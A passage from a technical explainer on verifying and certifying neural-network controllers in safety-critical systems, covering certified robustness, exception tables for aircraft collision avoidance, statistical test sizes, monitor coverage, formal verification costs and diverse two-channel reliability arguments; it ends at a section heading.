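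The layer guarantees only that outputs follow the rules, which usually prohibit certain actions and leave the choice of the right one to the network. In the example, a left turn satisfies the rule even if the safe manoeuvre was to turn right. Software must also be able to check a rule's condition from the input, which is easy for distances and angles but not for camera images. To apply a rule such as "if there is an obstacle on the track, do not answer 'clear'", the layer would already need a working obstacle detector.

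### Withholding answers that are not robust

Sometimes a tiny change to an image, such as a little noise, would change the answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give a classifier an extra output that means "cannot certify". The result is called a GloRo network. For each class i, the method needs a Lipschitz constant Kᵢ, a limit on how much the score yᵢ can change for each unit of change in the input. Let j be the class with the highest score and ε the size of the input change that the answer should withstand. The score of the extra output is the highest value, over all the other classes i, of:

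yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × ε

This represents the worst case, in which the leading score falls as fast as possible while a rival rises as fast as possible. If the extra output has the highest score, the network withholds its answer. Take scores of 4 for "obstacle" and 1 for "clear", with both constants equal to 2:

- For ε = 0.5, the extra output scores 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the system accepts "obstacle".
- For ε = 1, it scores 1 + 4 × 1 = 5, and the system withholds the answer.

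Every accepted answer stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε. This guarantee holds for each input separately and does not depend on how often different inputs occur, unlike the guarantee from conformal prediction. A certified answer can still be wrong, as with any proof of robustness.

The constants are calculated before the network goes into service, so the check takes almost no time. But the loss of accuracy can be large. On handwritten digits with ε = 1.58, 63% of the answers were correct and certified, the best result for any method at the time. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this ε is enough to turn two pixels from black to white. The network misread the digit or withheld its answer in the other 37% of cases, although ordinary networks read more than 99% of such digits correctly. With a smaller ε, the network would certify more answers, but only against smaller changes.

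The original method calculates the constants by multiplying the limits for each layer, which can give a result that is too high. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the combined limit is 6, even if no single change gets the maximum increase in both layers. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) points out that such loose limits can make the network reject more inputs than necessary.

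A limit that is too low is more dangerous, because the network could then certify answers that aren't robust. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that the original method of estimating the constants doesn't rule this out. The researchers therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The certifier calculates the constants after training, when there is time for a slower but provably valid method.

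### A network with a table of its mistakes

In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can correct every mistake a neural network makes on a list of inputs, because a table of the right answers already exists. ACAS Xu is one version of ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The designers calculated a score for every advisory in every state using a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible new states with known probabilities. In flight, ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the highest score.

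The full results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a much reduced table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 GB and would require at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can store nearly the same information in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A "Safety Net" combines the network with a small table of these exceptions:

1. Train the network on every entry in the original table.
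2. Run it on every entry and compare its advisory with the correct one.
3. Store each input on which they differ, together with the correct advisory.
4. In flight, look up the current state in the exception table first. Use the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise run the network.

The designers can test this network on its training data, which is normally a serious mistake, because they want it to memorise a finite list. It receives no new inputs as long as the system rounds every state to one on the list.

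*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, applied the method to two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal system has 40 subsystems, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. The vertical system has nine, one for each previous advisory.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
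|---|---|---|
| Inputs per subsystem | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement between network and table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The agreement rates imply about 7,500 exceptions in the horizontal system and 810,000 in the vertical one. Speed isn't a problem, since ACAS X updates its advice only once per second. The exception table corrects any error at a listed input, so a less accurate network needs a larger table, but even a very poor one would still give the right advisories if the table were large enough.

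Christensen and colleagues compared several network designs and found that three to five layers of 50 to 100 units usually left the fewest exceptions. Angles may have caused many of the horizontal errors, because bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The typical vertical network made far fewer errors than the typical horizontal one, so a few poor subsystems may account for the vertical system's lower average. If so, improving those subsystems would save the most memory.

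### How much memory the method saves

The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than the original 4 GiB table, and the vertical system is about 18 times smaller. These figures overstate the method's reduction in size, because the original covers far more situations. For example, the simplified horizontal system assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the full specification covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second).

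The Safety Net takes more memory than a simple table of advisories for the same inputs. The horizontal system has 40 × 53,792 ≈ 2.15 million inputs. With one byte for each advisory, a table in a fixed order would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. The same kind of table for the vertical system would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the Safety Net. The Safety Net saves memory compared with a table that stores the scores of all the advisories, but it doesn't use those scores in flight.

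Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the simple one-byte table, but not smaller than a table that packed two advisories into each byte.

The full ACAS Xu might benefit more from compression, but it would also have many more exceptions. The researchers estimate about 1.2 billion states for each subsystem. If the network still got 0.35% of them wrong, each subsystem would have about 4.2 million exceptions, which would take nearly 900 MB in the present format. That is more than the entire memory of the flight computer. Even if each exception took one-sixteenth of that space, 40 subsystems would need more than 2 GB. The study therefore demonstrates the principle but doesn't show that a complete system would fit in memory.

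### Grid points and continuous boxes

Christensen and colleagues checked the network only at the points of a grid. An aircraft is almost never exactly at one of these points, so their system rounds the current state to the nearest one. For example, the grid has points at distances of 2,000 and 3,000 feet, so the system treats an aircraft 2,600 feet away as 3,000 feet away.

The original system instead interpolates, which means that it calculates a weighted average of the scores at neighbouring points. This can lead to a different advisory. With invented scores:

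| Distance | Score for "turn" | Score for "clear of conflict" | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 10 | 4 | Turn |
| 3,000 feet | 5 | 7 | Clear of conflict |
| 2,600 feet, interpolated | 7 | 5.8 | Turn |
| 2,600 feet, rounded to 3,000 | 5 | 7 | Clear of conflict |

The Safety Net reproduces the table perfectly at both grid points but gives a different advisory from the original system between them.

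An earlier study by Damour and colleagues, which introduced Safety Nets in 2021, covered the space between the points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the researchers divided the possible inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check each one. A box passed only if every advisory the network could give inside it was proven consistent with the table. Any box without such a proof went into the exception table.

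The proof succeeded for 95.4% of boxes with one network design and 95.8% with another. These figures are lower than the 99.65% in the newer study, but the test was stricter. A box failed if the network gave a wrong answer anywhere in it, or if the verification program couldn't prove that every answer was correct. However, the proof was narrower in scope, covering only horizontal advisories at one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The networks were also much larger, at about 122 and 218 MB.

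The box method gives stronger evidence about real flight because it covers the states that aircraft pass through. The grid method covers more of the system and is simpler to repeat, but engineers would have to show separately, for example by simulating many encounters, that the rounded advisories still keep aircraft apart. Christensen and colleagues leave an extension to continuous inputs for future work.

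### What "100% correct" means

The claim that a Safety Net is 100% correct means that it gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point, not that every advisory prevents a collision. If the designers assumed that pilots respond within 5 seconds and a pilot takes 10, the table's advisory may come too late, and the Safety Net will give the same one. An advisory can also fail if a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance, because the system then gives the advisory for that distance rather than the actual one.

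Agreement with the table is still useful in certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants evidence that a network meets its requirements throughout its operational design domain, which testing a sample of inputs can't provide. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point satisfies several of the agency's objectives, since the table is the specification. The argument holds for the rounded inputs, but the designers must still justify both the table and the rounding.

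### Why the method does not carry over to camera images

A Safety Net requires a list of all possible inputs and the correct answer for each, and neither exists for a camera. Even a 10 × 10 image whose pixels are each either black or white has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. People would also have to label the images one by one, whereas the aircraft table supplies the correct advisory for each state.

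Rounding to the nearest stored image doesn't help either. Distances of 2,600 and 2,610 feet nearly always call for the same advisory, but if two images differ in only a few pixels, one may show an empty track and the other a distant person on the track.

A designer might instead store only the mistakes found in testing. If a detector gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong, a table with those 100 images would raise its score on that test to 100%. The table would almost never help in service, because the camera will practically never record exactly the same image again.

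On the freight train, an exhaustive table could determine how hard to brake. With 120 speeds and 200 distances, it would need only 24,000 entries, few enough to store without a network. But the table can be used only after the detector has found an obstacle and measured its distance.

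## What it costs to verify each control

A computer can check every entry in a table, but few controls are that easy to verify. For the others, engineers can test a sample of inputs, with the effort depending mainly on how rare failures have to be. They can also try to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The effort this takes depends mainly on the network and the size of the set.

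### Counting failure-free tests

If a component fails on a share p of its inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure probability below p with 95% confidence, engineers need enough tests to bring this chance down to α = 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ p

For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is very nearly 3:

- Failure probability below 10⁻⁴: 3 ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 30,000 tests
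- Hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour: 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours, or some 3,400 years

A fleet of 1,000 trains could collect those hours in 3.4 years if nobody changed the software in the meantime. Engineers can also skip the uneventful hours. The freight train meets an obstacle or degraded images about twice a day, or about 2.5 million times in 3,400 years of operation, so engineers could test the detector on that many recordings instead. The recordings have to be independent, though, so a video of one obstacle counts as little more than one test. Simulated images are easier to produce, but Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photorealistic image may still be unrealistic in ways that matter to a network. Engineers would therefore have to show that the network makes similar errors on simulated and real images.

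A component that only just meets the target, with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, would get through 30,000 tests without a failure only 5% of the time. A component ten times better would do so 74% of the time, and it would have to be nearly 60 times better to do so 95% of the time. A component that fails once can still support the claim, but this takes about 47,000 tests in total. With two failures, it takes about 63,000.

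### Joint failures need joint tests

Suppose two detection channels each pass 299 tests without a miss, which supports a miss probability below 1% for each. The tests don't justify multiplying these figures to claim a miss probability below 10⁻⁴ for the pair. If each channel was tested on a separate set of images, two channels that always miss the same obstacles could have produced the same results, and the pair's miss probability could be as high as 1%.

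To support a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁴ directly, engineers have to run both channels on the same 30,000 obstacles and find none that both miss. Either channel can miss obstacles that the other detects. But two channels that each missed 1% independently would average three joint misses in such a test, so they would usually fail it.

If the freight train's three modules fail independently, the predicted probability that all three miss is 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per demanding situation. By the same calculation as before, confirming that prediction would take about 730 million situations in which all three modules ran together. Confirming only that the system meets its target would still take the 2.5 million calculated above. Testing each module separately takes far fewer images, but it doesn't test whether the modules fail independently.

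### Monitors need errors to detect

A monitor's coverage is the share of the network's errors that it catches, so only inputs the network gets wrong can test it. If a monitor catches 99% of errors, the chance that it catches 299 in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. A test in which the monitor catches all 299 errors therefore supports a claim of at least 99% coverage at 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, the test needs 473 errors to support the same claim.

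A better network makes these errors harder to collect:

| Network's error rate | Inputs needed for 299 errors |
|---|---|
| 4% | about 7,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 3 million |

The freight train needed 99.997% coverage, and verifying that takes about 100,000 errors. If the network erred once in 10,000 inputs, engineers would need about a billion inputs to find that many errors.

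Engineers can collect errors faster by adding fog or noise to images, or by searching for inputs that confuse the network. But the coverage they measure applies only to these errors, which may be easier to detect than errors in service. Errors from an earlier version of the network are no substitute either, because a monitor's coverage can fall as the network improves.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to test, because correct answers are plentiful. At 10 images per second, a limit of one false alarm a day means at most one per 864,000 images. About three days of driving without a false alarm would be enough to verify this if the images were independent, but consecutive images are not, so engineers would need a longer test.

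Some monitors need a separate test for each part of their decision rule. Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that groups a network's internal values into boxes and estimates an error probability for each box. Limiting that probability to 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 correct answers per box, so 1,000 equally common boxes need 299,000 inputs. A box that receives only one input in a million would need 299 million inputs. At 95% confidence per box, about 50 of the 1,000 limits could also be wrong by chance. Making even one wrong limit unlikely takes nearly 1,000 correct answers per box.

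### The coupon-collector test

Random testing can leave doubts about whether the images covered every way in which a network goes wrong. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a test for the freight train's obstacle detector that addresses this:

1. Analyse the trained network and sort its training and validation images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without a change in the network's answer. Correct answers, missed obstacles and false alarms go into separate classes.
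2. Draw test images at random, in batches large enough for each batch to contain at least one image from every known class.
3. Measure the share of missed obstacles in each batch, and use the differences between batches to calculate an upper limit.
4. If an image belongs to no known class, add the class, enlarge the batches and continue testing.

The batch size comes from the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets a person must buy to collect every picture card in a series. The last few cards take longest because, by that point, most packets contain cards the collector already has.

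The worked example assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, for a total of 330 error classes. Together these account for 4% of images. The first error class turns up after 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 images on average, but the last takes 330 ÷ 0.04 = 8,250. Adding the waiting times for all the classes gives:

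8,250 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/330) ≈ 52,600 images

This is only an average, so Peleska and colleagues use batches of 90,000 images, which always covered every class in their simulations. Five batches, or 450,000 images, give an estimated miss probability of 2.0%, with an upper limit of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence. All these figures are illustrative, since the researchers had not yet applied the test to a real obstacle detector.

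Plain random sampling would take about 370,000 images for a similar result, so the class method does not save testing. Peleska and colleagues say its advantage is a better argument that the tests have exercised the whole network. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from real networks. Bensalem and colleagues note that other measures of how thoroughly tests exercise a network's internal structure correlate only weakly with the faults those tests find.

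The method also estimates how common an undiscovered class could be. In the simulations, a class containing 1 in 10,000 images appeared in all five batches, while one containing 1 in 100,000 was missing from one batch. The researchers conclude that any class they have overlooked must contain at most 1 in 100,000 images. The zero-failure formula gives a similar answer without simulation. If all 450,000 images fall within the known classes, then at 95% confidence, less than 3 ÷ 450,000, or about 1 in 150,000, of images fall outside them.

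These results depend on several assumptions:

- The test images are independent and occur as often as they would in service. When the researchers published the method, no public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks existed.
- The analysis assigns every new image to the right class.
- The number of classes is manageable. If the same 4% of images were divided among 330,000 classes, a batch would need about 110 million images on average.

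Even if all of them hold, the test bounds the miss probability of only one channel. It does not measure how often channels miss the same obstacle, so it cannot replace testing the channels together.

### Hoeffding's bound and the exact bound

Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used to choose a sample size for the sign detector, holds for any failure probability. This makes it wasteful when failures are rare. If only the upper limit matters and no test fails, the required number of tests is:

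n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2p²)

The exact calculation has p in the denominator where Hoeffding's has 2p², so the difference grows as p gets smaller:

| Claimed failure probability | Tests, exact zero-failure bound | Tests, Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻² | 299 | 15,000 |
| Below 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| Below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 150 million |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Hoeffding's bound is wide enough to cover the most variable case, in which a component fails half the time. Results vary much less when failures are rare, and the exact bound is tighter because it accounts for this. Exact bounds also exist for tests with some failures, so engineers who only count passes and failures have little reason to use Hoeffding's.

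Hoeffding's bound is more useful for averages of scores between 0 and 1. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) recommends two existing tools that work with such scores, RoMA and gRoMA, for certifying AI systems. RoMA runs the network on many slightly altered copies of one input and records its highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often they would exceed a limit. gRoMA repeats this for randomly selected inputs, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's bound to calculate the possible error in the average.

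Fitting a distribution lets engineers estimate probabilities far smaller than they could observe. Suppose the confidence in wrong answers averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the limit is 0.5. The limit is six standard deviations above the average, so a normally distributed value would exceed it about once in a billion times. But engineers can't tell from a few thousand samples whether the distribution has that shape so far from its average. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, for example when random typing errors alter the input to a language model.

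They nevertheless call the result a definitive upper limit on a system's true failure rate. This is too strong, because Hoeffding's bound does not cover errors in the fitted distribution. gRoMA also examines only inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so it measures how stable those correct answers are and leaves out obstacles that the network misses in unaltered inputs.

### Why proving properties of networks is hard

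Levy and Perl cite a result by Katz and colleagues that deciding whether a neural network has a given property is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but no known method always finds one quickly.

For ReLU networks, the difficulty is easy to see by building logic from ReLUs. Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The output below is 1 if "a or b or not c" is true and 0 if it is false:

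1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

A network can calculate many such clauses and add up the results. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, it subtracts a penalty of x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. With 50 clauses, the output can then reach 50 only if some combination of true and false values satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such a combination exists is an NP-complete problem, and a verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output stays below 50 would solve it quickly too.

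The result concerns the worst case. A particular network may be easy to verify, but no known method is fast for all of them.

### Branch and bound

Each ReLU is either active, when it passes on a positive sum, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of states, called activation patterns. Branch-and-bound verifiers try to rule out large numbers of patterns at once:

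1. Calculate limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the chosen set of inputs. If these limits prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, search for an input that violates the property. If the verifier finds one, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the question, pick a ReLU that could be active or inactive, and treat the two cases as separate problems.
4. Repeat the procedure for each case until the verifier has settled them all or runs out of time.

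The toy braking network can illustrate this. It calculates h₁ = ReLU(2s − d), h₂ = ReLU(d − s) and brake = 0.4h₁ − 0.2h₂ + 0.2. Suppose engineers want to prove that the brake command is at least 0.2 whenever d is no greater than s. The earlier proof for this network, which ignored the condition, showed only that the command is at least 0. That is too low to prove the property, and the verifier splits the problem at h₂:

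- If h₂ is inactive, it equals 0, and the command is at least 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.2.
- If h₂ is active, d is greater than s, which the condition rules out.

Both cases are settled, so the property holds. If a verifier runs out of time, engineers cannot conclude either that the property holds or that the network violates it.

### What verifiers can handle

Levy and Perl put the limit of exact methods at a few thousand neurons. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues put the limit at about 10,000 neurons for methods that calculate approximate bounds. Neither figure is a general limit any more. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest with a time limit for each question, has included image networks with millions of weights.

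The difficulty of verifying a network depends as much on the range of inputs as on the network's size. If engineers check only tiny changes to one image, most ReLUs stay in the same state. A network with 100,000 ReLUs, only 20 of which can change state, has at most 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns to check, far fewer than a network with 300 ReLUs that can all change state. Successful proofs for large image networks therefore usually cover only small changes to particular images, and engineers have to repeat the proof for each image. At five minutes per image, 10,000 images would take one computer about 35 days.

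Proving that a network has no errors also takes less work than counting its errors, which engineers must do to calculate a failure probability. Levy and Perl report an experiment on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. A program took hours to calculate the exact share of inputs that violated a property, and on slightly larger problems it reached the 24-hour time limit. RoMA estimated the same shares in under 16 minutes, and its estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1%. If the 1% refers to percentage points, the error could be nearly 100 times a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

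### Proving an ensemble correct

An ensemble of three networks, each with 300 ReLUs, has up to 2⁹⁰⁰ (about 10²⁷¹) joint activation patterns. A verifier that treats the ensemble as one large network may therefore have to check far more than three times as many cases as it would for one member.

A two-out-of-three vote on "obstacle" or "clear" is wrong only if at least two members are wrong on the same input. Engineers can therefore verify the vote by proving, for each of the three pairs, that its members are never wrong together. Each proof involves 600 ReLUs, which reduces the maximum to 3 × 2⁶⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁸¹) patterns.

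It takes less computation to prove that two particular members are always right, since the third can't outvote them. This requires two proofs, each covering at most 2³⁰⁰ patterns. But this approach can fail even when the ensemble is correct. If each member errs in a different part of the input range, the vote is right everywhere although no single member is. Engineers can then divide the range into parts and prove a different pair correct in each.

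This shortcut is limited evidence for the value of voting. If engineers can prove two members correct throughout a range of inputs, either one would have been enough there, and the vote mainly adds protection against hardware faults. The ensemble's other benefit is on inputs where nobody can prove the individual members correct, and verifying it there requires the harder joint proof or a joint test.

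Averages allow a similar shortcut. If separate proofs show that three networks' "obstacle" scores never fall below 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 for a set of images, their average never falls below about 0.57. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 will always sound for those images, even though one network might score below the threshold on its own.

### Added layers that hinder or help a proof

An added layer can make a network harder to verify. Clipping activations at an upper limit gives each ReLU a third possible state, because its value can be zero, between zero and the limit, or at the limit. For 300 ReLUs, the maximum number of combinations of states rises from 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) to 3³⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁴³). Clipping can also make verification easier by narrowing the range of values that reach later layers. Layers that sort scores, divide one by another or solve an optimisation problem are harder to verify,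 since a verifier designed for ReLU networks may have no way to bound their outputs.

A limit on the final output is much easier, because engineers can prove it without analysing the network at all. Let y be the network's brake command, and let the last stage calculate:

command = min(1, max(0, y))

The limiter's output lies between 0 and 1 for every number y, so the proof is the same for a network of any size. The code must also handle values of y that are not numbers. Dividing zero by zero, for example, produces the value NaN, and a limiter that only tests whether y is above 1 or below 0 will let it through.

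*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle in a monitor that keeps a simulated robot arm out of a forbidden region. The sensors are imprecise, so the monitor tracks the set of positions the arm might be in. The description of this set grows with every measurement, so the monitor regularly has to replace the set with a simpler one that contains it. An ensemble of small neural networks chooses which of four conventional methods to use for the replacement.

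All four methods produce a set that includes every possible position. If the sensor errors stay within their stated limits, the monitor therefore can't miss a violation, whichever method the networks select. A bad selection makes the set larger than necessary and causes more false alarms. For this guarantee, engineers have to verify the four methods and the program that applies them, but not the neural networks.

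A learned barrier function offers no such shortcut, because the safety proof depends on the network itself. Henzinger and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop. One program trains the function, and another looks for a state where the function breaks the safety condition. Any such state is added to the training data, and the loop repeats until the proof succeeds or time runs out. The computation needed for both training and proof grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

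The runtime check avoids most of this work because it covers only the states that the machine could soon reach. For example, a path through a six-dimensional grid of 10¹² points might pass through only 100 of them. But the machine has to repeat the check throughout its operation, and a flaw that a complete proof would have exposed during design may instead trigger the fallback while the machine is in use.

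### What a change invalidates

Engineers pay many of these costs again whenever the system changes:

| Change | Results that no longer hold | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Tests and proofs of the network; joint tests that include it; monitor and checker coverage | Proof of a final output limit; proof of a separate checker's own program |
| New camera | Tests and thresholds that relied on images from the old camera | Proofs about the network, for images within the proven set |
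| Changed alarm threshold | Measured coverage or false-alarm rate | Stored confidence values, which engineers can compare with the new threshold |
| Weaker brakes | Switching distances and barrier functions | Tests of obstacle detection |

A changed threshold often takes the least work to verify. If a monitor raises an alarm below 90% confidence and engineers increase the threshold to 95%, every error it caught before still sets off an alarm. The old coverage result remains valid as a lower limit, so engineers need to remeasure only the false-alarm rate. But if they chose the new threshold because it performs well on the stored data, they need fresh data to confirm the result.

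Replacing one member of an ensemble requires a new joint test, but engineers can reuse the other members' stored outputs and run only the new member on the test images. This works as long as nobody has used those images for training or for choosing between designs.

Retraining until a network passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose every new version has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and therefore a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-input test by luck. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 51%, even if each is tested on new images. Engineers can correct for this by planning for 14 attempts and dividing α by 14, which increases the test to about 56,000 inputs per version.

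If the network misses too many obstacles in testing, it must be retrained and tested again, which Gleirscher and colleagues expect to take considerable effort. They recommend first searching for pairs of similar images, such as images of two similar vehicles at a level crossing, where the network detects the obstacle in only one. Finding these flaws early can prevent a failed test later.

The table below compares what it takes to verify each control. Test sizes are for 95% confidence, and p is the upper limit on failure probability that engineers want to claim.

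| Control | Test effort | Proof effort | Rework after the network is retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with a vote | About 3 ÷ p inputs, with all members running on each | Up to 2⁹⁰⁰ patterns for three members of 300 ReLUs; up to 2 × 2³⁰⁰ if two can be proved separately | New joint test; new proofs for each changed member |
| Self-monitor | 299 detected errors for 99% coverage, or 3 million inputs if the network errs once in 10,000 | High, and impossible without a formal definition of a wrong answer | New coverage test and usually new thresholds |
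| Independent checker | As many network errors as for a self-monitor, plus tests for false interventions | Low for simple geometric rules; higher for the fallback and its physical model | New test with the network; the checker's own proof still holds |
| Activation clipping | Thousands of runs with deliberate hardware faults | Up to three states per unit instead of two | New limits, fault tests and network proofs |
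| Final output limit | A few tests of the code, including NaN | Very low, whatever the size of the network | None |
| Barrier layer | Tests of the machine's physical model | Moderate for a simple formula; exponential in the number of dimensions for a learned function | None if the barrier function and physical model stay the same |
| Exception table | One run for every listed input | Complete once every input has been checked | Another run for every input and a new table |

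## How much risk reduction can be claimed

How much credit an assessor gives a monitor depends on more than its test results. Even if the monitor catches all 299 errors in a test, the assessor still has to judge whether the resulting claim of 99% coverage will hold in service and whether the safety argument built on it is sound.

### Multiplying by coverage

The most common argument for a monitor or checker is a simple product:

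hazard rate with the monitor = hazard rate of the controller × (1 − coverage)

The formula is true by definition if coverage means the share of this controller's dangerous failures in service that the monitor keeps from causing harm. It gives a wrong result when engineers use a coverage figure from another source, such as an earlier version of the network. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, a monitor's coverage fell from about 75% to 58% as the network learned. Both numbers in the product are also estimates. If each is a limit at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 10%, so the product has only 90% confidence.

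Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, set out what engineers must show when a monitor can take control away from an AI and give it to an existing conventional controller:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds, and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The conventional controller can then avoid an unsafe state.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the conventional controller fail.

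A coverage test can support the first two claims if engineers follow each incident past the alarm to its end. The third claim needs separate evidence, because a fault that disables both the AI and the conventional controller at once may be too rare to appear in the test.

Winther and Fredriksen also consider a plant that already has a separate safety function, such as a reactor trip. They argue that adding AI to the plant's control system is then a reliability problem more than a safety problem, and that the safety case only has to show that the AI and its monitor cannot affect the trip. This leaves out how often the trip has to act. Take a trip that fails on 1 demand in 200:

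- One demand a year: one dangerous event in 200 years
- Ten demands a year, after an AI controller begins to upset the plant: one in 20 years

The plant is ten times more dangerous even though the trip is as reliable as before. In Winther and Fredriksen's proposed architecture, the monitor and the old controller keep demands on the trip rare, so the safety case still depends on the monitor's coverage.

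Engineers who add a second control often multiply the two controls' miss rates. Suppose a self-monitor catches 85% of a network's errors and an independent checker catches 90%, in separate tests. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of errors remaining, a risk-reduction factor of 67. But the errors that get past the monitor may be harder to catch than average. If the checker catches only 60% of those, 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% remain, and the factor is 17. The checker's catch rate therefore has to be measured on errors that the monitor missed.

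### A second channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is valid in one case even if two channels tend to fail on the same inputs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes this case, and the idea goes back to the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

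Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the pair never fails.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
3. The pair can then fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect.
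4. A difficult demand makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot change whether B contains a fault. For known values of p_A and p_B, the two events are therefore independent.

With p_A = 10⁻³ and a 1% chance that B is imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

Engineers can claim a risk-reduction factor of 100 for the second channel. The argument requires no assumption about how often the channels fail together, because step 2 already assumes the worst case. Like Littlewood and Rushby's, this calculation leaves out hardware failures, which engineers can add separately.

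The figure of 10⁻⁵ averages over the assessor's uncertainty about whether B is perfect. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the pair never fails. There is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, in which case the pair may fail on 1 demand in 1,000, as if B were not there. If a company installs the same checker in every vehicle, that 1% chance applies to the whole fleet at once, not to each vehicle separately.

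#### Estimating the chance of imperfection

Evidence for a small p_B can include a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby interpret p_B as the share of imperfect programs among all those a development process might produce. By the zero-failure formula, an organisation relying only on its record would need 299 earlier checkers from the same process, all perfect, to support a p_B of 1%. Few organisations could have such a record, so the figure has to rest partly on expert judgement. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* notes that the same probability is useful for a single system, when an assessor wants to know the chance that it will never fail in its lifetime.

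An assessor's doubts about the two channels can also be connected. If the engineers misunderstood the hazard, for example, both channels may be wrong for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a cautious bound. The third can be the probability C of a shared mistake that defeats both channels completely:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

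| Probability of a shared mistake (C) | Bound for the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

In the last row, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake cancels the entire benefit of the second channel. Shared parts are another danger. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330 had a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from its angle-of-attack readings, with no diverse backup. They take it as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

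#### Why a second network does not qualify

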